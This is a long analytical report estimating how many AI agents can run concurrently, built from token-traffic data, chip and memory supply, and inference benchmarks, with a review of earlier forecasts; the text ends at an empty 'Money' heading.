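# AI agents at much larger scale: how many could run, and what that would mean for jobs, security and the balance between states

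## What is an AI agent, and how many are running now?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent built on the same model can search files, run code, fill in a web form or send an email, and it continues until it finishes the task, fails or is halted. The number of agents that can run at once depends mainly on the supply of AI chips, and people now use estimates of that number in arguments about jobs, economic growth and military power.

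### How an agent works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing software test. The agent program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns an instruction, such as to open a certain file. The program opens the file, adds the contents to the record of the session and sends the whole record back. The model then returns an instruction to change one line, then another to rerun the test, and the loop continues until the test passes.

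Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Context length is the number of tokens a model must take into account while it works, and it grows quickly in agent work. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains that at every step an agent re-sends its instructions, its tool descriptions, the files it has read and the history of its earlier actions. Each step adds a little new information and requires a short reply.

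An AI agent can read far more text than it writes. In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer, published the figures for one session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model read 700,700 tokens of new text and another 32.5 million that it had processed earlier in the session, and it wrote 148,000, or about one token for every 224 it read. At full prices, the session would have cost $23.28.

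Running a trained model, as opposed to training it, is called inference. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes two stages of inference. First, the chips process all the input in parallel and store intermediate results in a cache. Then the model writes its output one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch both the model and the cache from memory. When a new step mostly repeats the previous step's input, the provider can reuse the cache and so charges far less for the repeated part. OpenRouter found that on current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token and a fiftieth as much as an output token.

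Compute means computing capacity, which analysts usually measure by the number and power of AI chips. Longer contexts use more compute and memory.

### Three ways of counting agents

Headlines about the number of agents mix up three counts. One is the number of agents that people have set up, such as the Pentagon's count of custom agents. Setting up an agent may only require saving some instructions and tool permissions under a name, and the agent uses no chips until somebody starts it.

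Another count is the number of people who have an account with an agent service. It shows how fast people are signing up, but not how much the agents do. If 10 million account holders each ran an agent for ten minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, only about 70,000 agents would be running at any moment. The number of accounts can also understate the number of agents running, because one programmer may leave twenty working overnight.

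The amount of work being done and the number of chips needed both depend on the number of concurrent agents, meaning sessions running at the same moment. One session running for one hour supplies one agent-hour, so an agent that never stops supplies 168 agent-hours a week, compared with about 40 hours from a full-time employee.

Even this count measures effort rather than results. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents that should halt after a failure but instead repeat the step in a loop, using tokens without making progress. Agents are also hard to define as units, because one agent can start others to handle parts of its task. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) lists bursts of such sub-agents among the normal features of agent traffic. A session with ten sub-agents can be counted as one agent or eleven, depending on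 the convention used. For estimating demand on chips, it makes sense to count each stream of model output separately.

### How much agents use today

Token traffic is the best available evidence on how many sessions are running, and the most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to models from dozens of laboratories. OpenRouter scores every API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself, on seven signals, such as how often the key calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. It then uses the score to label the key agentic, human or mixed. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) notes that these labels describe only how a key behaves, so a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key.

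On this measure, agents overtook humans on 6 February 2026. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, gives a widely repeated pair of figures, 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. These are often quoted without the period they cover. They are almost certainly daily totals, although *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* presents them as weekly, from a seven-day moving average to 10 August. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports that OpenRouter was already handling around 28 trillion tokens a week by about June, so a weekly total of under 9 trillion in August would mean that traffic had fallen sharply over the summer. Traffic was in fact growing fast, from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

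Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. In the week of 23 November, they used 8.3 times as many tokens as humans did.

Token counts exaggerate the agents' share of activity. In the same month, agentic keys accounted for 54% of spending and only 21% of requests. The difference comes from re-reading, which helped bring the average agentic request in October to 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one. OpenRouter found that in September just under 90% of agents' tokens were cached input and only around 1% were output, whereas output made up about 12% of human tokens. Agents were then using about seven times as many tokens as humans. Together, these figures suggest that models on the platform were still writing more for people than for agents, by a ratio of roughly 12 to 7.

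OpenRouter is also unusual in the market because its customers are mostly developers and lean towards open-weight models, whose files anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The usual estimate for worldwide traffic is about 5 billion tokens a second. It comes from the technology newsletter Exponential View, which estimated that all providers together handled 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Epoch AI cited the estimate in May 2026. Google alone reported 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely counting both input and output.

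Chris Clark, OpenRouter's co-founder, estimates that the platform's 28 trillion tokens a week were about 1% of world inference, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). That implies a world total of about 4.6 billion tokens a second, close to Exponential View's number, but this is only a rough check because it depends on Clark's guess. Token totals are also a poor guide to usefulness. When Google announced in 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort, not practical value.

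### A ceiling on the number running at once

The estimate that follows is the author's own calculation. It relies on the fact that a model writes one token at a time. If the world's models write a certain number of tokens each second, and one session writes at a known speed, then dividing the first by the second gives the number of sessions writing at that moment:

sessions = total tokens per second ÷ (r + 1) ÷ 35

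Here r is the number of input tokens for each output token, and 35 is the speed of one session in tokens per second, which Epoch AI uses as a rough minimum for a service to feel acceptable. In the same analysis, Epoch AI models a general request as 8,000 input tokens, a typical coding agent request as 25,000, and a longer agent session as 128,000, each with 1,000 output tokens. The table applies these three ratios, and two from actual agent use, to 5 billion tokens a second.

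| Input tokens per output token | Basis for the ratio | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Sessions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Epoch AI, general requests | 556 million | about 16 million |
| 25 | Epoch AI, coding agents | 192 million | about 5 million |
| 99 | OpenRouter, agents in September 2026 | 50 million | about 1.4 million |
| 128 | Epoch AI, longer agent sessions | 39 million | about 1.1 million |
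| 224 | Willison, one coding session | 22 million | about 0.6 million |

The first two rows give a ceiling of 16 million or 5 million sessions for the spring of 2026, assuming that agents used every token in the world. Some tokens had other uses. Google's traffic is about a quarter of the total, and much of it probably goes into summaries at the top of search results. But Quilici and colleagues report that long, many-step agent work now dominates production inference, so the correction for other uses may be modest. The ratio of words read to words written makes a bigger difference. Agents on OpenRouter read far more per word written than the ratios of 8 and 25 imply, and using their ratio lowers the ceiling to about 1.4 million, not far above the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's ratio for longer sessions gives.

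The figures in the last column also depend on token speed. Epoch AI's spot checks found that GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. If the typical session ran at 60, every figure in that column would fall by about two fifths.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The formula counts only sessions that are writing, but an agent also spends time waiting for a test to run or a web page to load. OpenRouter found a median gap of 8.5 seconds between requests from an agentic key. At 35 tokens a second, the output of a typical agentic request (1% of 86,200 tokens) would take about 25 seconds to write. If the gap runs from the end of one reply to the next request, about a third more sessions would be open than writing. The token total could also be too low if some providers leave cached tokens out of their published figures.

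*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, March 2026) gives a similar estimate of 6.8 million "digital employees". However, that figure is for what the world's computing power could support, while the table covers the traffic that models were handling, so the agreement does not confirm either number.

The larger problem is that these estimates are out of date. Both Google's traffic and Exponential View's world total had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and six months at that pace would roughly triple the traffic. That would raise the ceilings to about 50 million and 17 million by late 2026, and the estimate based on OpenRouter's ratio to about 4.5 million.

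OpenRouter's November traffic gives another estimate. Counting 79% of its 250 trillion weekly tokens as agent traffic, and assuming that 1% of that was output at 35 tokens a second per session, gives about 93,000 agent sessions generating output at once on that platform. If OpenRouter still carried 1% of world inference, the world figure would be around 9 million. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenRouter's traffic grew about ninefold between June and November, much faster than the world trend, so its share has probably risen. A few million concurrent agents at the end of 2026 seems the most reasonable estimate, though it could easily be off by a factor of three.

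### What "many times current scale" means

The baseline is so uncertain that the same forecast can imply very different amounts of growth. A projection of 100 million concurrent agents falls within the range that analysts give for chips shipped through 2027. That is about six times the spring ceiling of 16 million, but about seventy times the 1.4 million sessions that OpenRouter's ratio implies for the same period. It is twice the ceiling of 50 million for late 2026.

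A fair comparison of present and future numbers of agents needs to assume the same ratio of input to output, and the same speed, for both. Assuming short contexts for the future and long ones for the present will produce an enormous increase that is partly due to the mismatched assumptions. A projection from chip shipments also gives the number of agents the hardware could run if it did little else, whereas the present baseline comes from work that people were already asking models to do.

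If a few million sessions are running at once today, "many times current scale" begins in the tens of millions. That threshold refers to agents working around the clock, so a company could announce 50 million agent accounts and still be far below it.

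## How many agents could the chips shipped through 2027 run?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate by one of its researchers, Jason Li, of how many agents could run on the AI chips likely to ship from 2025 through 2027. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that these chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. With a cheaper model, they could support almost 2 billion.

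The method has two steps, which Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe in a summary. Li used projected shipments of memory to work out how many chips the industry could make, and then multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can serve:

concurrent agents = number of chips × sessions per chip

The estimate measures hardware in Nvidia GB300 chips, about 1.5 million of which had reached customers by the end of 2025. It counts one continuously running session as one agent and assumes that the chips run only agents.

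### From memory to chips

Li's estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip, because Li and Bye say this supply limits chip production. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply by value. Other buyers get so little that these four cannot gain much more by outbidding them, so a projection of memory output is also a projection of chip output.

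A rack of 72 GB300 chips holds 20.7 terabytes of this memory, or about 288 gigabytes per chip. An exabyte (a million terabytes) is enough for roughly 3.5 million GB300s. Chips from Google, AMD and Amazon carry different amounts, so Li expressed the whole supply in "GB300 equivalents".

Other data from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate, which is not Li's own, of how many chips this means. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold a combined 3.4 million or so GB300s and GB200s (a slightly older version), which Epoch AI put at roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If a GB200 counts the same as a GB300, the world had the equivalent of about 8.5 million GB300s.

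Epoch AI's separate tally of memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, gives a similar number. It puts the total for AI chips shipped at 68 to 75 million terabytes a second. A GB300 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so the total is equivalent to 8.5 to 9.4 million GB300s. The comparison assumes that this tally also runs to about the end of 2025.

Computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but only 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured. At those rates, 8.5 million GB300 equivalents would become roughly 60 to 90 million over the two years to the end of 2027. A few million of these would be chips from before 2025, which Li left out, but that hardly changes the total.

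These are chips shipped, and some will start work late. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay them.

### From chips to sessions

One chip can serve many agents at once because they can share the work of reading the model from memory. In a May 2026 analysis of inference, Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), running on a rack of 72 linked chips. Before the rack can write a token, it has to read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes, which takes just under a millisecond. If a hundred sessions are waiting for their next token, one reading serves them all, while a rack with a single user would do almost as much reading for a hundredth of the output.

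Each extra session also adds work of its own, because the rack has to read that session's cache and do its calculations. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI gives this simplified formula for the time, in milliseconds, that a rack of GB200s needs to serve B sessions:

time = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read the model a thousand times, once for each output token. Reading one session's cache takes 0.5 milliseconds, and doing one session's calculations takes 1.5. Reading and calculating can happen in parallel, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Up to about 870 sessions, reading is slower, and each added session raises the rack's total output. Beyond that, calculation is slower, and adding sessions slows the others without raising total output.

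Longer contexts greatly reduce the number of agents each chip can run. With 25,000 input tokens, the turning point falls from about 870 sessions to 130. After adjusting its model to match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per session, that is about 165, 50 and 4 sessions per chip, a 40-fold drop for a context 16 times as long.

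Inputs to real coding agents are near the long end of this range. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median input of 88,000 tokens in a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, with one request in ten exceeding 272,000.

Even so, four sessions per chip is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI's formula assumes that chips process the full input of every request from scratch, but an agent can reuse cached results for most of its input if the system still has them when the next request arrives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, a data storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider. They ran 512 coding sessions on eight Nvidia B300 chips, or 64 per chip, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

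A test by WEKA and Nebius shows that the same chips can support very different numbers of agents, depending on where the system keeps earlier results. When it could keep them only in the chips' own memory, it ran out of room, and 60% of its input processing was repeated work. Only 44% of successful requests produced a first token within five seconds. After the companies added a shared store on ordinary flash drives, that share rose to 97%, and each chip wrote 3.7 times as many tokens an hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result.

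The number also depends on how fast each agent has to run, because a system can handle more requests at once if each runs more slowly. Nexithon Technologies cites results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. Each request received 161 tokens a second when the system handled five at a time, but about 32 when it handled 1,536. At the higher load, the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive for one in ten requests.

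A fair benchmark therefore sets the speed first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding sessions on a system to find the most agents the system can sustain while meeting set performance targets. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists about 1,106, 859 and 381 simultaneous sessions for a GB300 system at three increasing speeds. If those figures are for a full rack of 72 chips, that is about 15, 12 and 5 sessions per chip.

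Li's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from serving benchmarks for that model. The resulting 1.9 billion agents, spread across the 60 to 90 million chips reconstructed above, work out to about 20 to 30 sessions per chip. That is higher than the SemiAnalysis figures, if those describe a full rack, and well below the 64 in the WEKA test. It is therefore plausible for agents that run at a moderate speed and reuse most of their context.

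The same calculation implies that each agent running on Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, would need one to three GB300s to itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour. On these rough numbers, the hardware for a Fable 5 agent costs about $2 to $7 an hour, compared with about 10 cents for a DeepSeek agent.

### The results, and what they mean in working hours

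Li's estimate covers five models, with the lowest result for Fable 5 and the highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table also shows the results as full-time equivalents, each equal to the working time of one full-time employee, about 40 hours a week.

| Model | Concurrent agents | Full-time equivalents, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | about 140–250 million |
| All frontier models in the estimate | 30–170 million | about 140–720 million |
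| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | about 8 billion |

The estimate for Fable 5 is a range, while the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a single figure, probably because DeepSeek publishes its model and Anthropic does not. Anyone can run DeepSeek V4 Pro on a known set of chips and count the sessions, but outsiders have to infer how much hardware a closed model needs. Anthropic has since released a stronger version, Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the Fable 5 figures no longer describe the best model on the market.

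The same chips could run 30 to 60 times as many DeepSeek agents as Fable 5 agents, a gap larger than any plausible error in the number of chips. A single estimate of the number of agents in 2027 therefore depends on an assumption about how good a model most agents will use.

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as an employee who works 40. Multiplying 170 million by 4.2 gives 714 million, close to Stewart's 720 million. At the low end, multiplying 30 million by 4.2 gives 126 million rather than 140 million, so the unrounded estimate must be nearer 33 million agents.

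Li and Bye compare these totals with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Even the lowest total amounts to more hours of work than those workers do, though the comparison does not account for the quality of the work.

The estimate also assumes that every agent is busy at night and at weekends. If agents had work only half the time, the number of full-time equivalents would halve. An agent busy for 24% of the week works 40 hours, the same as one employee. Agents that help office staff in a single time zone could easily fall to that level, because they work only during the day and spend some of it waiting for replies. A cloud provider can fill some of the idle time with customers in other time zones or with jobs that can wait until night.

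### What the agents would have to earn

Li and Bye also estimated the chips' revenue. They assumed that only 20% of the computing capacity would run models for paying customers, at today's API prices, the rates AI companies charge per token for access to their models. The other 80% would be available for uses such as training new models, research and free services. On these assumptions, the chips would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year.

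Annualised revenue of $2.6 trillion or $5.3 trillion by the end of 2027 would be far above AI companies' current path, even though they are growing very quickly. The leading developers' annualised revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year, and Li and Bye calculate that it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if this continued. Stewart puts the current figures at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. To get from their combined $105 billion in October 2026 to $2.6 trillion by the end of 2027, revenue would have to grow about 13-fold a year, and to reach $5.3 trillion it would have to grow about 23-fold a year.

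If selling 20% of capacity at today's prices brings in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, the companies would need to sell only 4% to 8% to bring in $1 trillion and stay on their current path.

So if the chips arrive on schedule, at least one of the assumptions behind the revenue figure is probably wrong. Customers could want far more agent work than the recent trend suggests. Prices could keep falling, so that the same number of agents would earn less. AI companies could keep more than 80% of the chips for their own training and research, or some chips could stand idle. Li and Bye do not predict which of these will happen, but they say the result could be a glut of agents.

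The 20% assumption also gives a more cautious count of agents. If paying customers had a fifth of the chips, they could run about 6 to 34 million frontier agents at once, or 380 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The low estimate of 6 million is not much above the few million agents that probably run today. Running nonstop, the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 28 to 144 million full-time employees. This count leaves out the many agents that AI companies use in their own research, which run on the other 80% of the chips.

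### How fast capacity is growing

Analysts have usually measured the supply of AI chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations the chips can do each second. FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run, because the speed at which a chip writes tokens often depends more on how fast it can read its memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and the links between chips.

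Comparing chips by agent capacity and by arithmetic speed can give results that differ by a factor of ten. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the agent tasks in Li's index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, the Nvidia chip from two generations earlier. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for running models. Links between chips also affect capacity. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the two use the same kind of processor.

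Li then combined the index with data on chip sales and found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, comes from newer chips being better suited to the work.

If capacity multiplies by the same factor g every year, it takes log N ÷ log g years to grow N-fold. The table applies this formula to Li's two rates and to the longer-run growth of computing capacity since 2022.

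| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Years to 10-fold | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents, latest year | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3.3-fold | Computing capacity, since 2022 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 2.6-fold | Computing capacity, latest year | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The top row extrapolates from a single year that may have been unusual. Customers were replacing older chips with GB300s and similar models, which are far better at running agents. This switch raises the average quickly, but once it ends, growth falls back towards the rate for computing capacity unless the next generation of chips brings another large improvement. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected slower growth in inference capacity, about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length.

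Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 in Nvidia's tests. This is a manufacturer's best case for its own product, and it measures output per unit of electricity rather than per chip. But if even a modest part of the gain appears in normal use, agent capacity could keep growing faster than raw computing power for another year or two. Li's October estimate might then be too low, because a Rubin chip would run many more agents per gigabyte of memory than a GB300.

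Bogaart and colleagues report that the total computing capacity of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They also see signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

All of these rates are for a fixed kind of work. If users move to larger models or give their agents longer contexts, the number of agents will grow more slowly than the capacity to run them.

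Dividing Li's estimate of 30 to 170 million frontier agents by the growth rate of 4.6 suggests that the chips in place at the end of 2026 could run about 7 to 37 million. Li and Bye assume that a fifth of that capacity goes to paying customers, which would be enough for about 1.3 to 7.4 million agents. Token traffic implies a few million agents in use in late 2026, which is within this range. Both estimates are rough enough that the match could be a coincidence, but they rest on largely separate evidence, one on chip supply and the other on the number of tokens that models process.

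## How far can these projections be trusted?

Li's estimate is one of several attempts to convert computing power into a number of workers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it then had. Its median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, so the top of the range is about 750 times the bottom. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens an AI model needs to do a day of human work.

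### One company, several answers

Epoch AI began by estimating, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI's models handled each day. The first estimate was based on computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated from news reports that OpenAI's inference chips were equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on traffic, with about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside software that calls the models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

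People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's traffic of 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a programmer an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's traffic would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

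Older estimates often compared chips with the human brain. In a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 AI workers. Epoch AI called this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the two figures differ by a factor of only 70.

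Even a factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the brain calculation treats a worker as a brain running 24 hours a day, while the token methods assume an eight-hour day. Using eight hours for both raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000, a twentieth of the median.

A brain-based estimate is also a poor guide to how much computation the models that companies run need. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The brain figure would matter if some future kind of AI needed far more computation than language models do.

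The software tasks are the best of these measures because they connect tokens to finished work. But they cover only one field, and the ratio of tokens to work varies a lot between fields. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about it. Epoch AI also stresses that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the count applies only to tasks that the models can already do.

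Counting workers from tokens has become harder because agents re-read so much text. Models worldwide were processing about 5 billion tokens a second in spring 2026, or 430 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that would be 1.8 billion workers. But the same traffic could come from fewer than 16 million sessions, and perhaps only 1.4 million. A method that divides total tokens by human thinking speed will therefore show a growing workforce whenever contexts get longer, even if the agents finish no extra work.

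### How earlier forecasts have held up

Some of the first counts were based on the idea that a company with enough chips to train a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that GPT-4's training run took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each.

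Davidson expected the chips that trained GPT-5 to be able to run 3 million copies of it, assuming that it would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4, or about 5 trillion. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so a copy would need 17 to 100 times less computation than Davidson had assumed. OpenAI's traffic in October 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day, was equivalent to about 22 million copies running at 10 tokens a second.

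Other forecasts from 2024 went higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of perhaps 100 million human equivalents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Applying the same reasoning to a range of future training runs gives from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers, depending mostly on how many tokens an AI needs to match a person.

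Training chips may also be the wrong basis for an estimate. A company whose agents earned more per chip than any other use could outbid other customers for rented computing capacity. The world's supply of chips, which Li counts, would then limit the number of agents, although long-term rental contracts would slow the company's access to that capacity.

The best-known forecast of this kind is part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario of very rapid progress. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that by late 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing capacity. The supplement's detailed table lists only 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second, compared with 500 words a second in the summary. Total output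 in the table is therefore less than 40% of the headline figure.

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean estimated that 1,000 of the specialised chips AI companies might design for themselves by 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

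Dean's calculation used an average context of 20,000 tokens. The coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's benchmark have a median input of 88,000 tokens. At that length, the same memory would hold about 100,000 copies instead of 440,000.

The hardware part of Dean's forecast can now be compared with later figures, which are given in H100 equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power).

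| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | over 15 million |
| Power for those chips | 15 gigawatts | over 10 gigawatts |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about threefold |
| Leading company's stock in 2025 | 1 million on average | about 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's computing costs in 2026 | $30–40 billion | close to $40 billion a year (Anthropic, third quarter) |

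The figures for the world's stock of AI compute and its power use come from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the growth rate comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives Anthropic's spending, and the October 2025 estimate includes OpenAI's stock of compute.

Dean started from too high a base and expected slower growth than occurred, and the two errors largely cancel out. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the latest year measured, it would reach about 39 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

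The success of the chip forecast does little to support the projection of a million superintelligent copies. That projection also depends on a chip that did not exist when Dean wrote, and on AI research speeding up so much that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters within a year. Dean called the section on how companies would divide up their chips a "best guess not an informed forecast". In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

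### Why longer contexts cut the number of agents

In Epoch AI's May 2026 model of inference, making inputs 16 times as long cuts the output of the same chips 40-fold, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. One reason is that a language model compares each token in a prompt with all the tokens before it. A prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons, because it has 16 times as many tokens and each is compared with about 16 times as many others. The rest of the work grows only 16-fold, so the total computation grows by a factor between 16 and 256.

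Writing the answer gets slower too, because the sessions in a batch can share one read of the model's weights, but each session's cache has to be read separately. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 280 megabytes, and at the same rate 128,000 tokens would need about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of GB300s would have room for about 72,000 of the short caches or 4,500 of the long ones.

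Memory speed sets a tighter limit than memory size. If the rack filled its 20.7 terabytes with caches, it would have to read nearly all of them for each new token. At its top speed of 576 terabytes a second, this would take 36 milliseconds, so each session would get 28 tokens a second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as acceptable. In test runs, systems reached only about 30% of their top memory speed.

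Providers can recover some of the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

The absolute numbers in this model are uncertain. Before Epoch AI adjusted it to match real hardware, the model overestimated performance in the test runs about fivefold on average, though by less at heavy loads. The largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figures for a rack are extrapolated. The estimated effect of context length is more reliable because it follows from how AI models work.

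By choosing longer or shorter inputs, users could change the number of agents that can run by more than chipmakers do. Moving from 25,000-token to 128,000-token inputs cuts output 12-fold. Epoch AI projects that inference capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would take two years of new chips to make up the loss. Reusing caches avoids much of the repeated processing of the same text, but the chips still have to store and read the caches.

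### What could leave chips unbuilt or idle

#### Memory and packaging

Dean expected chip production to grow only about 1.65-fold a year, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit. Better designs would multiply computing power by another 1.35, so Dean forecast that the chips made in 2025 would have 2.2 times the total computing power of those made in 2024. Epoch AI found that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold.

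The industry got around its bottlenecks faster than Dean thought likely. This is a slight reason to trust Li's estimate more, since it depends on a similar projection of memory shipments, but the evidence covers only one year.

#### Power and construction

Electricity looks like a more serious problem. Li's chip supply, as reconstructed in the previous section, is roughly 60 to 90 million GB300 equivalents. Dean puts the peak power use of a B200, an earlier chip of the same generation, at 1.7 kilowatts including data centre equipment. At that rate, Li's chips would need about 100 to 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, at least ten times what the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. Dean forecast 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States, or about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

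A single company has come close to a tenfold increase in two years. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, a ninefold rise. The whole industry would now have to grow about that fast from a much larger base. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If total power grew at the same pace, AI would have about 53 gigawatts at the end of 2027, enough for 31 million of these chips. That is about half the low estimate of chips and a third of the high one. The shortfall in agents would be smaller, because newer chips do more work per watt.

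Even short delays matter when capacity is growing so quickly. If capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and every data centre opened six months late, about half the scheduled capacity would be running at the end of 2027.

#### Money

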